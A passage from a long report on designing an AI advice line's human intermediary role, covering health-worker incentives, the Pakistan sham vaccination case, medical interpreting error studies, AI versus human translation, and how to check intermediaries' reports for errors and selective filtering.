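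Workers do not always put their employer's priorities first, however. Even where planners want health workers to concentrate on education, the workers tend to favour the clinical services that villagers value more. An intermediary could likewise spend the week helping callers get appointments, which the callers would appreciate, and leave the reports to the overseers unwritten.

### Activists paid by the task

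India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), about a million women from the communities they serve, face a conflict between their role as activists and the way they are paid. *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (2025), a written answer to parliament from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, describes ASHAs as volunteers who receive incentives for tasks, but also lists "health activist" among their roles. They can earn up to 1,000 rupees a month in team bonuses that depend on "monitored performance indicators". An ASHA who encouraged her neighbours to question a health programme could therefore cost herself and her colleagues money.

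Sumitha, Anand and Erayoor (2026) report in *Working at the frontlines, trailing behind in fair remuneration* that ASHAs in the state of Kerala received a monthly honorarium of 7,000 rupees in October 2025. That was about 232 rupees a day, when the minimum wage for unskilled work was 675 a day. ASHAs whose task payments fell below 2,500 rupees lost half the honorarium, so falling 100 rupees short meant losing 3,500. The money came three or four months late, and the paperwork needed to claim it ran into the women's own time.

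ASHAs also had to answer police questions about people who had died and attend political events. Villagers who see a health worker helping the police may reasonably wonder what else she tells officers.

In 2025 Kerala's ASHAs protested outside the state government's offices for 266 days. They demanded an honorarium of 21,000 rupees, and a newly elected government has since raised it to 12,000. Sumitha and colleagues are public health students who openly support the strikers, so their account gives one side of the dispute, but they take the pay rules from government orders.

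Pay per case creates a more direct conflict when the worker is supposed to help someone make a choice. ASHAs receive a payment for each sterilisation client they counsel, persuade and follow up. To see how these workers respond to doubts, Sehgal and colleagues had an actor phone the 20 ASHAs in their study, who did not know the call was a test. In half the calls, she played a mother of four daughters whose family wanted a son. When she asked who would look after her in old age, one ASHA answered that another pregnancy would be risky. The caller accepted this but said her husband and mother-in-law still wanted a boy, and the ASHA repeated the warning.

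Most of the responses passed over the caller's concern in ways like these. This does not show that the payments were to blame, because the study had no comparison group on fixed pay. The same habits also appeared in calls about spacing births, and one ASHA said her training had taught her to keep explaining. But a payment for each client gives the worker a reason to treat refusal as failure, whereas Sehgal and colleagues count an informed refusal as a legitimate outcome. An advice-line intermediary who earned a bonus for every booked appointment would have the same reason to hurry a caller who wanted to talk to her son first.

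Poor funding and insecure jobs can also discourage workers from speaking up. For *Generational perspectives and advocacy barriers among community health workers*, Gines, Rodriguez and Lobaina (2025) surveyed 306 workers at two statewide events in Texas. Limited funding was the most frequently mentioned barrier to advocacy (48.4 per cent). Workers in their first year reported more organisational barriers and discrimination than others. People who attend such events are probably more outspoken than most, so the survey may miss those who have given up on advocacy.

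For *A realist perspective on optimizing community health workers' roles and functions*, Buthelezi, van Rensburg and colleagues (2025) observed community health workers' visits to 15 households in rural South Africa and interviewed the workers, their clients and their supervisors. They concluded that insecure employment, low pay and the lack of feedback on the data workers collected undermined the work. Similarly, an intermediary who never hears what the overseers did with a report can't tell the callers who contributed to it, and those callers may not contribute again.

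### Dividing a bonus in Sierra Leone

Paying people per task can work well when everyone wants the task done. Deserranno, Caria and colleagues tested this in Sierra Leone's national community health programme in *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations* (2022). The workers were part-timers, often farmers or shopkeepers, who visited pregnant women and families with young children for a fixed allowance of about $18 a month. Each supervisor trained about eight workers, joined them on some visits and helped them win the villagers' trust.

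The researchers randomly assigned 372 health units to four groups. In three groups, each visit that a worker reported by text message earned a bonus of 2,000 leones (about $0.25). The bonus went entirely to the worker in one group, entirely to the supervisor in another, and half to each in the third. The fourth group received no bonus. The researchers surveyed a random sample of households in each village to count the visits that actually took place.

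| Who received the bonus | Visits per household in six months | Text reports per worker per month | Share of visits reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.3 | 5 | 23% |
| Worker only | 7.4 | 26 | 90% |
| Supervisor only | 7.4 | 11 | 41% |
| Half each | 8.7 | 19 | 51% |

Splitting the bonus produced 17 per cent more visits than giving it all to one person, and a 61 per cent larger gain over no bonus. Deserranno and colleagues attribute this to the two jobs supporting each other, since training is more useful to a worker who is motivated to make visits. Supervisors who received the whole bonus could have shared it with workers, but they shared very little. In a later survey, three-quarters of supervisors thought it inappropriate to pay workers for more visits.

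Households were 7.1 percentage points more likely to trust their health worker under the split bonus than under no bonus. But families had little reason to object to a visit, and the health ministry also wanted more visits. The experiment did not test whether a worker would pass on a complaint that the ministry did not want to hear.

It does show that reports can mislead. An official who saw only the text messages would have concluded that workers who received the whole bonus were the most active, when those who shared it made more visits. Checkers contacted the households named in a random quarter of the reports, and in every group fewer than 4 per cent of workers had ever reported a visit that the household did not confirm. These checks kept workers from inventing visits but did not stop them from leaving real ones unreported. If the advice line paid for each complaint the intermediary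 passed on, a rise in complaints might only mean that the intermediary had started writing more of them down.

### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

The damage can be much greater when an employer secretly uses health workers for its own purposes. In early 2011 the United States Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city as cover for collecting DNA from the children in the compound. Afridi hired low-ranking health workers who did not know the campaign's real purpose. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse in July. The Pakistani Taliban then stepped up their propaganda against vaccines, accusing vaccinators of spying and claiming that polio drops were a plot to sterilise Muslims.

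Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021, *In Vaccines We Trust?*) measured how vaccination changed, using survey records of 18,795 young children in 115 districts. They counted a vaccine only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card. They compared children born after the news with children whose parents had mostly decided about vaccines before it, then compared this change between districts with more and less support for Islamist parties, where they expected the propaganda to carry different weight. If vaccination had fallen by 2 percentage points in a low-support district and by 20 in a high-support one, this method would attribute the extra 18 points to the news and the propaganda.

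In districts with high Islamist support (the 90th percentile), vaccination fell by 23 to 39 per cent relative to districts with low support (the 10th). The government had not cut back its vaccination drives more in high-support districts, so the likely cause was that fewer parents wanted vaccines. Parents also became less likely to take sick children to formally trained doctors. Polio cases rose by about 0.8 per district for each standard deviation of extra Islamist support, which was roughly the average number of cases per district.

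The study cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda, which might have done much less harm without a true story to build on. It also compares districts with one another, so it would miss any fall in vaccination that was equal across the country.

The vaccinators could not protect the families by being honest, because they had not been told the truth themselves. An advice line is unlikely to become a cover for spies, but the authority that runs it might hand callers' details to immigration officials or search the intermediary's notes for benefit fraud. An intermediary who had promised callers privacy would then have misled them without meaning to. The promise therefore has to come from the authority as well, and callers need to hear it before they confide in anyone. In Pakistan a promise came too late. The White House announced that the CIA would stop using vaccination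 programmes as cover, but only after a public outcry that included a protest letter from the deans of 12 public health schools.

### Comparing the remedies

The authority has at least five ways to reduce the pressure on its intermediary. Neither the Sierra Leone experiment nor the Pakistan study tested privacy promises or protection against dismissal, so the case for those two measures rests on the failures they are meant to prevent.

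| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Employment by a third party | Overseers punish a bad report through pay or contracts | A management fee, and less contact with the overseers |
| Joint supervision | Overseers alone decide what counts as good work | Panel members' time, and some conflicting instructions |
| Fixed pay | The intermediary earns more if callers give a particular answer | Possibly less effort on routine tasks |
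| A public list of what the intermediary reports | Callers learn too late who has their information | Overseers lose some useful details |
| Protection against dismissal | The intermediary keeps quiet to keep the job | A poor intermediary is harder to remove |

A third party, such as a charity or a university, is only as independent as its funding. In Sierra Leone an outside consulting firm paid the bonuses every month without delay, which would have been a great improvement for the ASHAs in Kerala. But the firm had worked extensively with the government, so this is better evidence of reliable payment than of independence. A charity that has to win the authority's contract again every year may itself pressure the intermediary to be agreeable. Funding the charity three years in advance would make this less likely, though the authority might then be stuck with a bad charity.

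The community could pay the intermediary, an arrangement that Werner admired in Mexico. Martín, who coordinated the village programme there, earned 1,600 pesos a month, about the same as his neighbours. When someone shot his brother, the surgeon charged 20,000 pesos, more than a year of Martín's pay. He had to leave the programme and work in the United States for two months to cover the bill. Community funding made him independent of the health ministry but did not protect him in an emergency. In a richer place, the residents who gave the most money might also expect the most attention.

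Under joint supervision, a manager at the authority could check translations and deadlines while a panel of six callers judged whether the published reports matched what people in the community were saying. The authority should pay panel members for their time, which at two hours a month each comes to 144 hours a year. It should also make sure that whoever coaches the intermediaries cannot dismiss them. The supervisors in Sierra Leone trained workers but did not hire or fire them, and an intermediary will admit a mistake more readily to someone who cannot end their contract.

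Fixed pay is the easiest of the five to introduce, but the Sierra Leone results suggest that it can reduce effort. To reward effort, the authority can pay for a task regardless of the result. For example, it could pay $10 for each follow-up interview, whether the caller praised or condemned the advice line. The authority would have to pick the callers at random, or the intermediary might interview only those who are easy to reach. It should never pay for booked appointments, closed complaints or high satisfaction scores.

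### What callers can keep private

Callers should be able to read or hear, in their own language, what will happen to the things they say. A notice for the advice line might contain these points:

- The authority keeps every conversation with the AI system, and its overseers may read it.
- What you tell the intermediary separately stays with the intermediary unless you agree to share it.
- The intermediary tells the overseers about problems that several callers have, without names or details that could identify anyone.
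- If someone's life is in danger, the intermediary will tell the clinician on duty, and will tell you first if there is time.
- The authority and the intermediary will not give your information to the police, immigration officials or your employer unless the law requires it.

The first point may discourage some people, but without it, callers could wrongly think that only the intermediary sees their messages. A lawyer should check the other points. For instance, if the law requires health staff to report child abuse, the notice must say so plainly.

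The woman who stopped taking her tablets is a hard case under this notice. If stopping could kill her, the intermediary has to call the clinician. Otherwise, the intermediary should urge her to speak to the clinician herself and ask her permission to report the problem without naming her. If she refuses, the overseers may not learn that the answer was misleading until another caller mentions it or they find it in the system's records. That delay could harm someone, which is the main argument against strict confidentiality. The argument for it is that callers who expect the intermediary to repeat everything would not have mentioned the tablets.

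Confidentiality also conflicts with the role description, which requires the intermediary to quote people exactly and say who is speaking. A description such as "a caller's son" will often identify the speaker well enough. In a small community, though, a staff member could recognise a family from one angry sentence, so the intermediary needs permission to quote anything said in private. This will make some reports less convincing.

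### Protecting the job

The escalation rule already forbids the authority from punishing the intermediary for using their powers in good faith. But a manager who wants to get rid of someone over unwelcome reports is more likely to cite the budget or let the contract run out. The intermediary should therefore have a three-year contract, and if the authority doesn't renew it, it should have to give written reasons to an official outside the overseers' chain of command. The contract can list the grounds for dismissal, such as inventing quotations, breaking confidentiality or taking money from callers.

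New intermediaries need this protection as much as established ones, since the Texas workers in their first year reported the most organisational barriers. A normal trial period would leave them exposed to dismissal while they are still learning how much criticism the overseers will tolerate. The authority could keep a six-month trial but end a contract in that time only if the callers' panel agrees. After the trial, an honest intermediary who is bad at the job might stay for another two and a half years, so the contract should also allow dismissal for repeated poor work that both the manager and the panel have documented.

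### Warning signs

Complaints to the intermediary can fall because the system's answers have improved or because callers have stopped trusting the intermediary. If the answers have improved, callers should also be finishing their conversations and booking the appointments they need. If more callers are breaking off halfway, or relatives have started to call in their place, callers may have lost trust. The authority can have someone who does not work for the advice line interview some of them.

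Reports that always meet the employer's target are another bad sign. Suppose the overseers want fewer than 5 per cent of conversations to distress callers, and the intermediary reads a random 200 each month. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the monthly count will average ten but often be as low as seven or as high as 13. The chance of finding eight or nine distressed callers, just under the target, six months in a row would be only about one in 5,000. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a true rate a little below 5 per cent, but someone else should read the same conversations.

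The intermediary's diary can also show whether forms are taking up time meant for callers, or whether managers are asking for favours outside the job, as officials did with the ASHAs. An intermediary can also be too loyal to the community. If they always report that the community wants risks softened, and never mention a caller who wanted the plain facts, they may be protecting the community's reputation or avoiding a quarrel with neighbours. Better pay and a safer contract would not solve that problem, because the pressure comes from people the intermediary meets every day.

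## Measuring and reducing errors in what is passed on

Intermediaries can get a message wrong even when their pay is secure and they have no wish to please anyone. A *relaying error* is an omission, addition, substitution or distortion in what an intermediary passes on. Most of what researchers know about these errors comes from studies that analyze transcripts of hospital interpreters at work.

### Types of error

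Researchers usually sort errors into five types. An *omission* leaves something out, an *addition* puts in something nobody said, and a *substitution* replaces one thing with another. *Editorialising* means adding a personal opinion as if it were part of the message. *False fluency* means using a wrong or invented word. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives the example of an interpreter who says "ear-o" because they don't know "oreja", the Spanish word for ear.

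Any of the five could alter the son's complaint to the advice line, "You should not have used that word to my mother while she was alone."

| Error | What the overseers read | What they might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "You should not have used that word to my mother." | The system should never use the word with her |
| Addition | "You should not have used that word to my mother while she was alone. I want an apology." | An apology would settle the matter |
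| Substitution | "You should not have used that word to my mother while she was ill." | He is worried about her health, not about who was with her |
| Editorialising | "You should not have used that word to my mother while she was alone. Everyone here finds it offensive." | The whole community has complained |
| False fluency | "You should not have used that word to my mother while she was lonely." | The system should check callers for loneliness |

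Each of these five errors could lead the overseers to fix the wrong thing, but a doctor might rate them all as harmless because none would endanger the mother's health. So the authority should ask callers as well as clinicians to judge how serious an error is. The panel of callers that helps supervise the intermediary could do this.

### How researchers count errors

*Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 32 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in California. Professional interpreters worked in person at five visits and by video at 22. At the other five, the interpreter was the patient's adult child or a nurse untrained in interpreting. The researchers divided the transcripts into 2,944 stretches of speech, each ending when the speaker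 paused or someone else began. Coders who did not know what kind of interpreter was present marked each stretch as accurate or labelled it with its most serious type of error. Two doctors then rated how much each error could affect the patient's care.

The interpreters made errors in 30 per cent of the stretches. Ad hoc interpreters made them in 54 per cent, professionals in person in 25 per cent and professionals on video in 23 per cent. About two-thirds of the errors were omissions. The doctors rated only 7.1 per cent of the errors as moderately or highly significant, so about 2 per cent of all stretches (0.30 × 0.071) contained a serious error. That is roughly two serious errors per visit. In one visit, a doctor prescribed two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours and the interpreter said every four hours, which could add up to 6 grams of the drug a day instead of 4.

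Nápoles and colleagues found a sixth type of error, in which the interpreter answers a question instead of translating it. Ad hoc interpreters did this in 16 per cent of stretches and professionals in 1 per cent. An advice-line intermediary would make the same error by telling the overseers what the mother wants without asking her.

The best-known figures come from children's medicine and are easy to misread. In 2003 Glenn Flores and colleagues counted 396 errors in 13 visits, or about 30 per visit. *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012), a larger study, reports 1,884 errors in 57 visits to two emergency departments in Massachusetts. Errors that could have affected care made up 12 per cent of the errors by professional interpreters, 22 per cent of those by ad hoc interpreters, and 20 per cent of those in visits with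 no interpreter.

These are shares of errors, not of statements, so an interpreter with a lower share of serious errors can still do more harm. One who makes 100 errors in a visit, five of them serious (5 per cent), does more harm than one who makes ten, two of them serious (20 per cent).

Interpreters' training mattered more than their job title. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, 2 per cent of them potentially consequential, while those with less training made 33, 12 per cent of them potentially consequential. Multiplying these figures suggests about one potentially consequential error every four visits for the better-trained interpreters and about four per visit for the others. The comparison is rough because it rests on 20 visits and because people who seek out training may be more careful anyway. But years of experience made no clear difference,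 so an authority should not assume that a new intermediary will learn accuracy on the job. A hundred hours of training takes two and a half working weeks, a small addition to a three-year contract.

*A systematic review of whether the number of linguistic errors* (2024) found that professional interpreters seemed to make fewer errors than patients' relatives and friends, but had no clear advantage over medical staff without interpreter training. The importance of training may help to explain this puzzling result. The reviewers counted anyone employed as an interpreter as a professional, whatever their education, so this group may have included people with very little training. Medical staff also know the vocabulary. The review found only seven studies that compared professional with ad hoc interpreters, and their methods differed too much to combine the results. A few small studies cannot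 show that medical staff interpret as well as professionals, and the reviewers still recommend professionals first, medical staff second and relatives last.

The people in an interpreted conversation are poor judges of its accuracy. In the California clinic, clinicians rated all three kinds of interpreting similarly, even though ad hoc interpreters made errors twice as often. Patients preferred the video interpreters but rated in-person professionals no higher than ad hoc interpreters. An authority that surveys its overseers about the intermediary may learn that they find the reports clear and helpful, but not whether the reports are accurate.

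### Errors about prognosis and wishes

Errors can do more damage when doctors and families are discussing what a dying patient would want. A 2008 study by Pham and colleagues examined ten such discussions, all with trained medical interpreters, in intensive care units at two hospitals in Washington State. Kleinpell's *How Effective is Communication in the ICU* (2008) reports that the interpreters altered 55 per cent of passages (322 of 583). According to *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), a post on the palliative care blog Pallimed, the researchers judged 77 per cent of the alterations potentially significant. Nearly all of these hindered the conversation, though a few helped it.

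In one conference, a doctor said that a cancer was progressing very rapidly, but the interpreter told the family that it "starts gradually". In another, a doctor asked a woman whether she and her husband had ever discussed what his wishes might be, but the interpreter asked whether they had discussed "what was awaiting him".

The second error is harder to detect. If the family later sees the cancer spread quickly, they will realise something was wrong. But if the wife answers "yes", the doctor will believe she knows her husband's wishes, when she has only said that they talked about his future.

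The 77 per cent figure cannot be compared directly with the 7.1 per cent in California because the researchers measured different things. Pham and colleagues counted an alteration as significant if it could affect medical facts, rapport or the discussion of a patient's values. They also used "editorialising" for any passage that combined at least two of the other error types, while Nápoles and colleagues used it for personal opinions. An authority should keep to one set of definitions so that it can tell whether its intermediary is improving.

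Other interpreters in intensive care altered what was said about as often. Sinow, Corso and colleagues (2017), in *Alterations in Spanish Language Interpretation During Pediatric Critical Care Family Meetings*, found alterations in 56 per cent of interpreted utterances at nine meetings about critically ill children. Longer utterances contained more alterations.

The direction of translation may also matter. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* recorded 20 emergency interviews in which relatives interpreted between Azeri and Persian. The relatives omitted and added more when translating the patient's Azeri into the doctor's Persian than when translating the doctor's words for the patient. Those who lived with the patient added the most, perhaps because they thought they already knew the answers. This is a concern for the advice line, where most messages go from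 callers to overseers. But Pham's trained interpreters altered the families' words only slightly more often than the clinicians' (58 per cent of passages against 54), so the problem may be smaller among professionals.

Some of what families miss never reaches the interpreter. *Families with limited English proficiency receive less information and support* (Thornton, Pham and colleagues, 2008), a study by the same research group, found that families in interpreted conferences received less of both, and that part of the difference was fewer supportive statements from clinicians. The same could happen on the advice line if overseers write curt replies whenever they know that someone will have to translate them, and a check on the translation would not detect the problem.

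### AI and human interpreters

If software relayed messages more accurately than people, the authority could limit the intermediary to explaining them. Findings from 2026 vary widely with the system, the language and whether the words are spoken or written.

Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 passages from recordings of doctors in real consultations, keeping every "um" and unfinished sentence. In early 2026 a researcher read them aloud to Google Translate's voice mode in six languages, while qualified interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English originals translated each version back into English. A clinician who did not know which versions came from the app then judged whether the errors mattered medically.

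The app made clinically significant errors in 33.3 per cent of passages and the interpreters in 4.8 per cent. These are shares of passages, so they are not directly comparable with Flores's 12 per cent. The app got 4 of the 28 Spanish and Vietnamese passages wrong, but 24 of the 56 in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The interpreters made three of their four errors in Amharic, where the app made four, so replacing a weak interpreter with the app might change little.

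The overall difference is large, but the results for individual languages look less reliable. The clinician was supposed to review only passages that already had a language error, yet the published table lists eight Burmese passages with a clinical error and only four with a language error. The passages averaged 78.5 words, about four times the length Sinow and colleagues recommend, so both the app and the interpreters might do better with shorter ones.

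A purpose-built system did much better in Spanish. *Evaluating LingualAI*, published in May 2026, compared the LingualAI application with certified interpreters on scripted ear, nose and throat consultations. Bilingual clinicians rated the recordings on five-point scales without knowing which came from the AI. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would meet the standard for a quality if they could rule out its scoring more than 0.30 points below the interpreters. It met the standard for terminology (0.07 points behind), meaning (0.13) and completeness (0.14), but not for clarity (0.50), cultural appropriateness (0.39) or fluency of speech (1.13). It conveyed the facts almost as well as the interpreters but did worse on qualities that affect how a patient hears them.

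Language models may translate much better than Google Translate, at least with text. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026), eight medical interpreters scored translations of 40 exchanges from consultations in Taiwan on a scale from 0 to 5. The median accuracy score was 5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2 for Google Translate. But GPT-4o worked from written transcripts, and the study included no human translations for comparison. The researchers also left out exchanges that all the systems had translated identically, which probably made the gap look wider.

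None of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Current models probably make fewer errors, especially in widely spoken languages, but it isn't safe to assume how many fewer they make in languages with few speakers.

The advice line works mostly in writing, where the evidence for AI is stronger. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) reviews one study in which GPT-4o's Spanish versions of instructions for young patients were comparable to professional translations. In another, AI matched professionals on some measures in Spanish but not in Chinese, Vietnamese or Somali. A third study found that people who corrected a machine's draft could match or outperform professional translators in much less time.

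Briva-Iglesias also warns that fluent output is a poor sign of safety. A human interpreter who is struggling often hesitates or asks for help, while a model's wrong sentences can read as smoothly as its right ones. The authority could test a current model by having it translate 100 old messages from its own callers. A skilled translator would score the model's translations and the intermediary's. If the model does well, it can write first drafts for the intermediary to correct, which would give the intermediary more time to ask callers what they meant.

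### Ways to prevent and catch errors

Keeping sentences short is the easiest precaution. Sinow and colleagues advise doctors to speak fewer than 20 words at a time and to ask interpreters to interrupt them. The 2024 review also recommends short sentences because they lower the risk of omissions, probably by giving the interpreter less to remember.

Another way to reduce the load on memory is remote simultaneous interpreting, in which an interpreter in another place translates while the speaker is still talking. A summary by the International Medical Interpreters Association (IMIA) describes a study in which other interpreting methods had 12 times the rate of medical errors of at least moderate significance.

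The intermediary's memory matters less in writing, but it will matter when they phone callers. Short sentences also do little to preserve tone, since a translator can soften a six-word sentence as easily as a long one. Pham and colleagues suggested that doctors meet the interpreter beforehand to agree on the approach and the terms. On the advice line, the overseers and the intermediary could keep a shared glossary of sensitive words such as "cancer", "risk" and "refuse", with notes on how callers react to each translation.

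Most checks made after a conversation need a record of the original words. The advice line stores its written conversations, but a phone call leaves nothing to check unless someone records it. Recording private calls for the overseers would break the promise that callers can speak to the intermediary in confidence. With the caller's permission, the intermediary could record a call for an outside checker, who would report errors without revealing what the caller said. Some callers will refuse, and errors in what the intermediary passes on from those calls will be harder to find.

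In *back-translation*, the method that Feinberg and colleagues used, a second translator puts a translation back into the original language without seeing the original. This is most useful for the overseers' replies to callers, because the overseers cannot read the callers' language but can compare the back-translation with what they wrote and notice that "every six hours" has become "every four".

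Back-translation is much worse at detecting errors in tone and values. Mr A's son objected to the Ojibway word "manitoc" because it evokes being eaten. A back-translator would probably have translated it as "cancer", so the doctor would have seen a match and learned nothing about why the word caused distress. The back-translator can also introduce a new error, which Feinberg and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the poor Amharic results.

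A *check interpreter* reads or hears the original, so can notice a change of tone. In some court cases, one side hires a second interpreter to listen to the official one and object to mistakes. On the advice line, a check interpreter could translate a sample of callers' messages without seeing the intermediary's versions, then compare the two. The comparison should reveal whether the intermediary has turned a furious message into a polite request.

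But a check interpreter from the same small community may be a friend of the intermediary, or may also want the community to sound polite. Hiring someone from another town would help more with the friendship than with the wish to sound polite. Two good translators will sometimes disagree about how angry a sentence is, so when they do, the authority should ask the caller rather than assume one of them made a mistake.

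A language model can reduce the check interpreter's work by choosing which messages to check. Suppose the intermediary translates 1,000 messages in three months and makes serious errors in 20. The model translates the same messages and flags any where its version differs in meaning from the intermediary's. If it flags 15 of the 20 bad translations and 98 of the 980 good ones, the check interpreter reads 113 messages instead of 1,000 and can find 15 of the errors. The reduction would be smaller in a language the model handles badly, because it would flag more good translations. The model may also miss changes of tone, so the check interpreter should read some unflagged messages too.

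The best way to check that a caller's values have been understood correctly is to ask her, because only she knows what she meant. Feinberg and colleagues recommend *teach-back*, in which a doctor asks patients to explain in their own words what they have understood. The intermediary can use it when passing a reply to the caller. Before the authority reports to the overseers, it can show the caller what it plans to say and ask her to correct it.

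This works only if the caller sees the same message as the overseers. An intermediary could show her a faithful version in her own language and send the overseers a softer one, so someone other than the intermediary, or a language model, should translate the overseers' version back for her. She may also say "yes" out of politeness, so "What would you change?" is a better question than "Is this right?" The son can confirm only his own complaint, so his mother has to confirm anything the report says about what she wants.

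### Checking reports about patterns

No caller can confirm a report such as "Older women stop replying once the system mentions cancer." To check it, the authority needs a second person to read the same conversations and answer the same questions about them without knowing the first reader's answers.

The percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose the intermediary and a second reader each judge whether the caller was upset in 60 conversations. Each marks 12 callers as upset, but they agree on only nine of them. They also agree that 45 callers were not upset, so their answers match in 54 of 60 cases, or 90 per cent. But two people who each marked 12 conversations at random would match in 68 per cent of cases on average, because both would leave most conversations unmarked.

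*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Two researchers in the Google Translate study had an agreement score of 0.85 on a trial set of 20 passages, but they were judging whether words matched, which is easier than judging whether someone was upset. A low score on the advice line would not show which reader was wrong, and it could also mean that "upset" was not clearly defined. The two readers should discuss the conversations they disagreed on, write a better definition and test it on new conversations.

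### How many reports to check

The authority probably cannot check every report, so it has to choose a sample. If 2 per cent of reports contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of including at least one of them.

| Reports checked | Chance of finding an error if 1% are seriously wrong | If 2% are | If 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |
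| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 150 | 78% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

By the same calculation, if the true rate were 2 per cent, a sample of 150 reports would contain no serious errors only about 5 per cent of the time. An authority that checks 150 reports and finds no serious errors can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 2 per cent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of reports checked, here 3/150. Finding no serious errors in 20 reports shows only that the rate is probably below about 14 per cent.

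These figures hold only if the checker notices every serious error. If the checker notices only 70 per cent of them, the chance of finding at least one in 100 reports falls from 87 to 76 per cent, and 150 clean reports rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent. To test the checker, the authority can slip a few deliberately altered translations into the sample and count how many the checker finds. It should include some in which only the tone is wrong, and remove them all afterwards so that no overseer acts on one.

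The authority also has to decide whether to count errors by statement or by report, since counting by statement can make the same errors look much rarer. In the California clinic, about 2 per cent of stretches of speech contained a serious error. If each report contained ten statements with that error rate, and the errors were independent, about 18 per cent of reports would contain at least one serious error (1 − 0.98^10).

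A random sample is inefficient if serious errors are concentrated in difficult messages. The 2024 review found that the gap between professional and ad hoc interpreters tended to be wider for severe diagnoses such as incurable cancer. Suppose the intermediary sends 500 reports, 60 of them about grave news. Ten of the 500 contain serious errors, and six of those are about grave news. A random sample of 100 reports would contain two of the errors on average, while checking all 60 reports about grave news and 40 random others would uncover at least six. The authority should publish separate error rates for the two groups, because the combined rate from this sample would overstate the intermediary's overall error rate.

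In either case, the authority should choose which reports to check after the intermediary has sent them, so that the intermediary cannot take extra care with only those. A sample of reports cannot include complaints the intermediary never reported, so detecting selective reporting requires a different check.

Small samples are better for finding errors than for measuring progress. Two serious errors in 100 reports are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2 and 7 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 2 per cent after a training course, the authority would have to check about 1,100 reports from before the course and 1,100 from after it. An intermediary who sends 500 reports every three months would take more than a year to write those 2,200 reports.

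Counting all errors shows sooner whether the course has reduced them. If the share of statements with any error falls from 30 to 20 per cent, about 300 statements from before the course and 300 from after it should be enough to detect the change. But most of those errors will be harmless, and an intermediary could reduce the total by avoiding trivial omissions while still softening every angry message. The authority should therefore keep a separate count of errors that change what callers want or how strongly they want it, even if a trend takes a year or more to appear.

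## Detecting selective filtering

An intermediary can pass every check on accuracy and still mislead the overseers. Suppose callers send the advice line 200 complaints in a month, and the intermediary quotes 60 of them in the monthly report, all perfectly translated. Forty of the 200 complaints object to a rule that the overseers wrote, such as the rule that the system names possible diseases, but the report includes only four of those 40. If the intermediary had picked complaints without regard to their subject, the report would have included about 12, and the chance of it including four or fewer would have been roughly one in 1,000.

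*Filtering* is a patterned choice of what to pass on and what to hold back. Errors tend to average out, since a tired translator might omit a criticism of the overseers one day and a compliment the next. Filtering biases reports in one direction, so overseers who read a year of them will be as wrong as those who read a single report, but more confident. A check interpreter can't help much, because the missing complaints never reach the report.

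Error and filtering can overlap. Rollins (2025) describes a consultation in Montreal in which a doctor suggested prunes instead of a medicine for constipation. The patient's son, who was interpreting, incorrectly told the doctor that the patient agreed. One such statement is an error, but if the son turned every refusal into agreement, he would also be filtering, and the doctor would think the patient was unusually agreeable.

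### Questions that stop at the interpreter

In the best-known study of filtering in hospitals, *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper*, Brad Davidson (2000) examined how staff interpreters worked between English-speaking doctors and Spanish-speaking immigrant patients in internal medicine. He argues that interpreters take part in the diagnosis because they judge which of the patient's remarks are relevant enough to pass on to the doctor.

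Davidson found that the interpreters' main priority was to keep the interview on track and the doctor on schedule. They often translated selectively. They also often answered patients' questions themselves, and the doctor did not necessarily know that anyone had asked. So a patient might ask three questions and leave satisfied with the answers, while the doctor thought the patient had asked nothing. A doctor who sees many such patients could easily conclude that they are passive or don't care much about their treatment.

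The interpreters' answers may have been good. An interpreter who has heard a doctor explain the same tablets fifty times probably knows whether to take them with food. But the doctor never learns that the patient was worried enough to ask. Davidson accepted that interpreters can't simply repeat what each side says, but thought they could still treat both sides evenly. He blamed the gap between what hospitals officially ask of interpreters and what interpreters do, which lets the practice continue unmonitored.

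### One exchange about chest pain

In *Toward understanding practices of medical interpreting* (2000), Galina Bolden shows filtering line by line in recordings of two consultations at a hospital in the American Midwest. Both patients were Russian immigrants with chest pain, and they had the same staff interpreter, who spoke Russian and English very well and had some training.

In the first consultation, the doctor asks a man of about 65 whether he is having a problem with chest pain. The interpreter asks him, in Russian, only whether he has chest pain. After four seconds of silence, the man says that it is hard to say, but sometimes it happens. The interpreter asks whether it happens once a week or once every two weeks, instead of translating this answer. The man says no, it depends on the circumstances of his life. The interpreter asks whether those circumstances currently cause him pain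 once a week or more often. The man replies that it is sometimes more often. The interpreter then reports to the doctor for the first time, saying, "Once or twice a week maybe."

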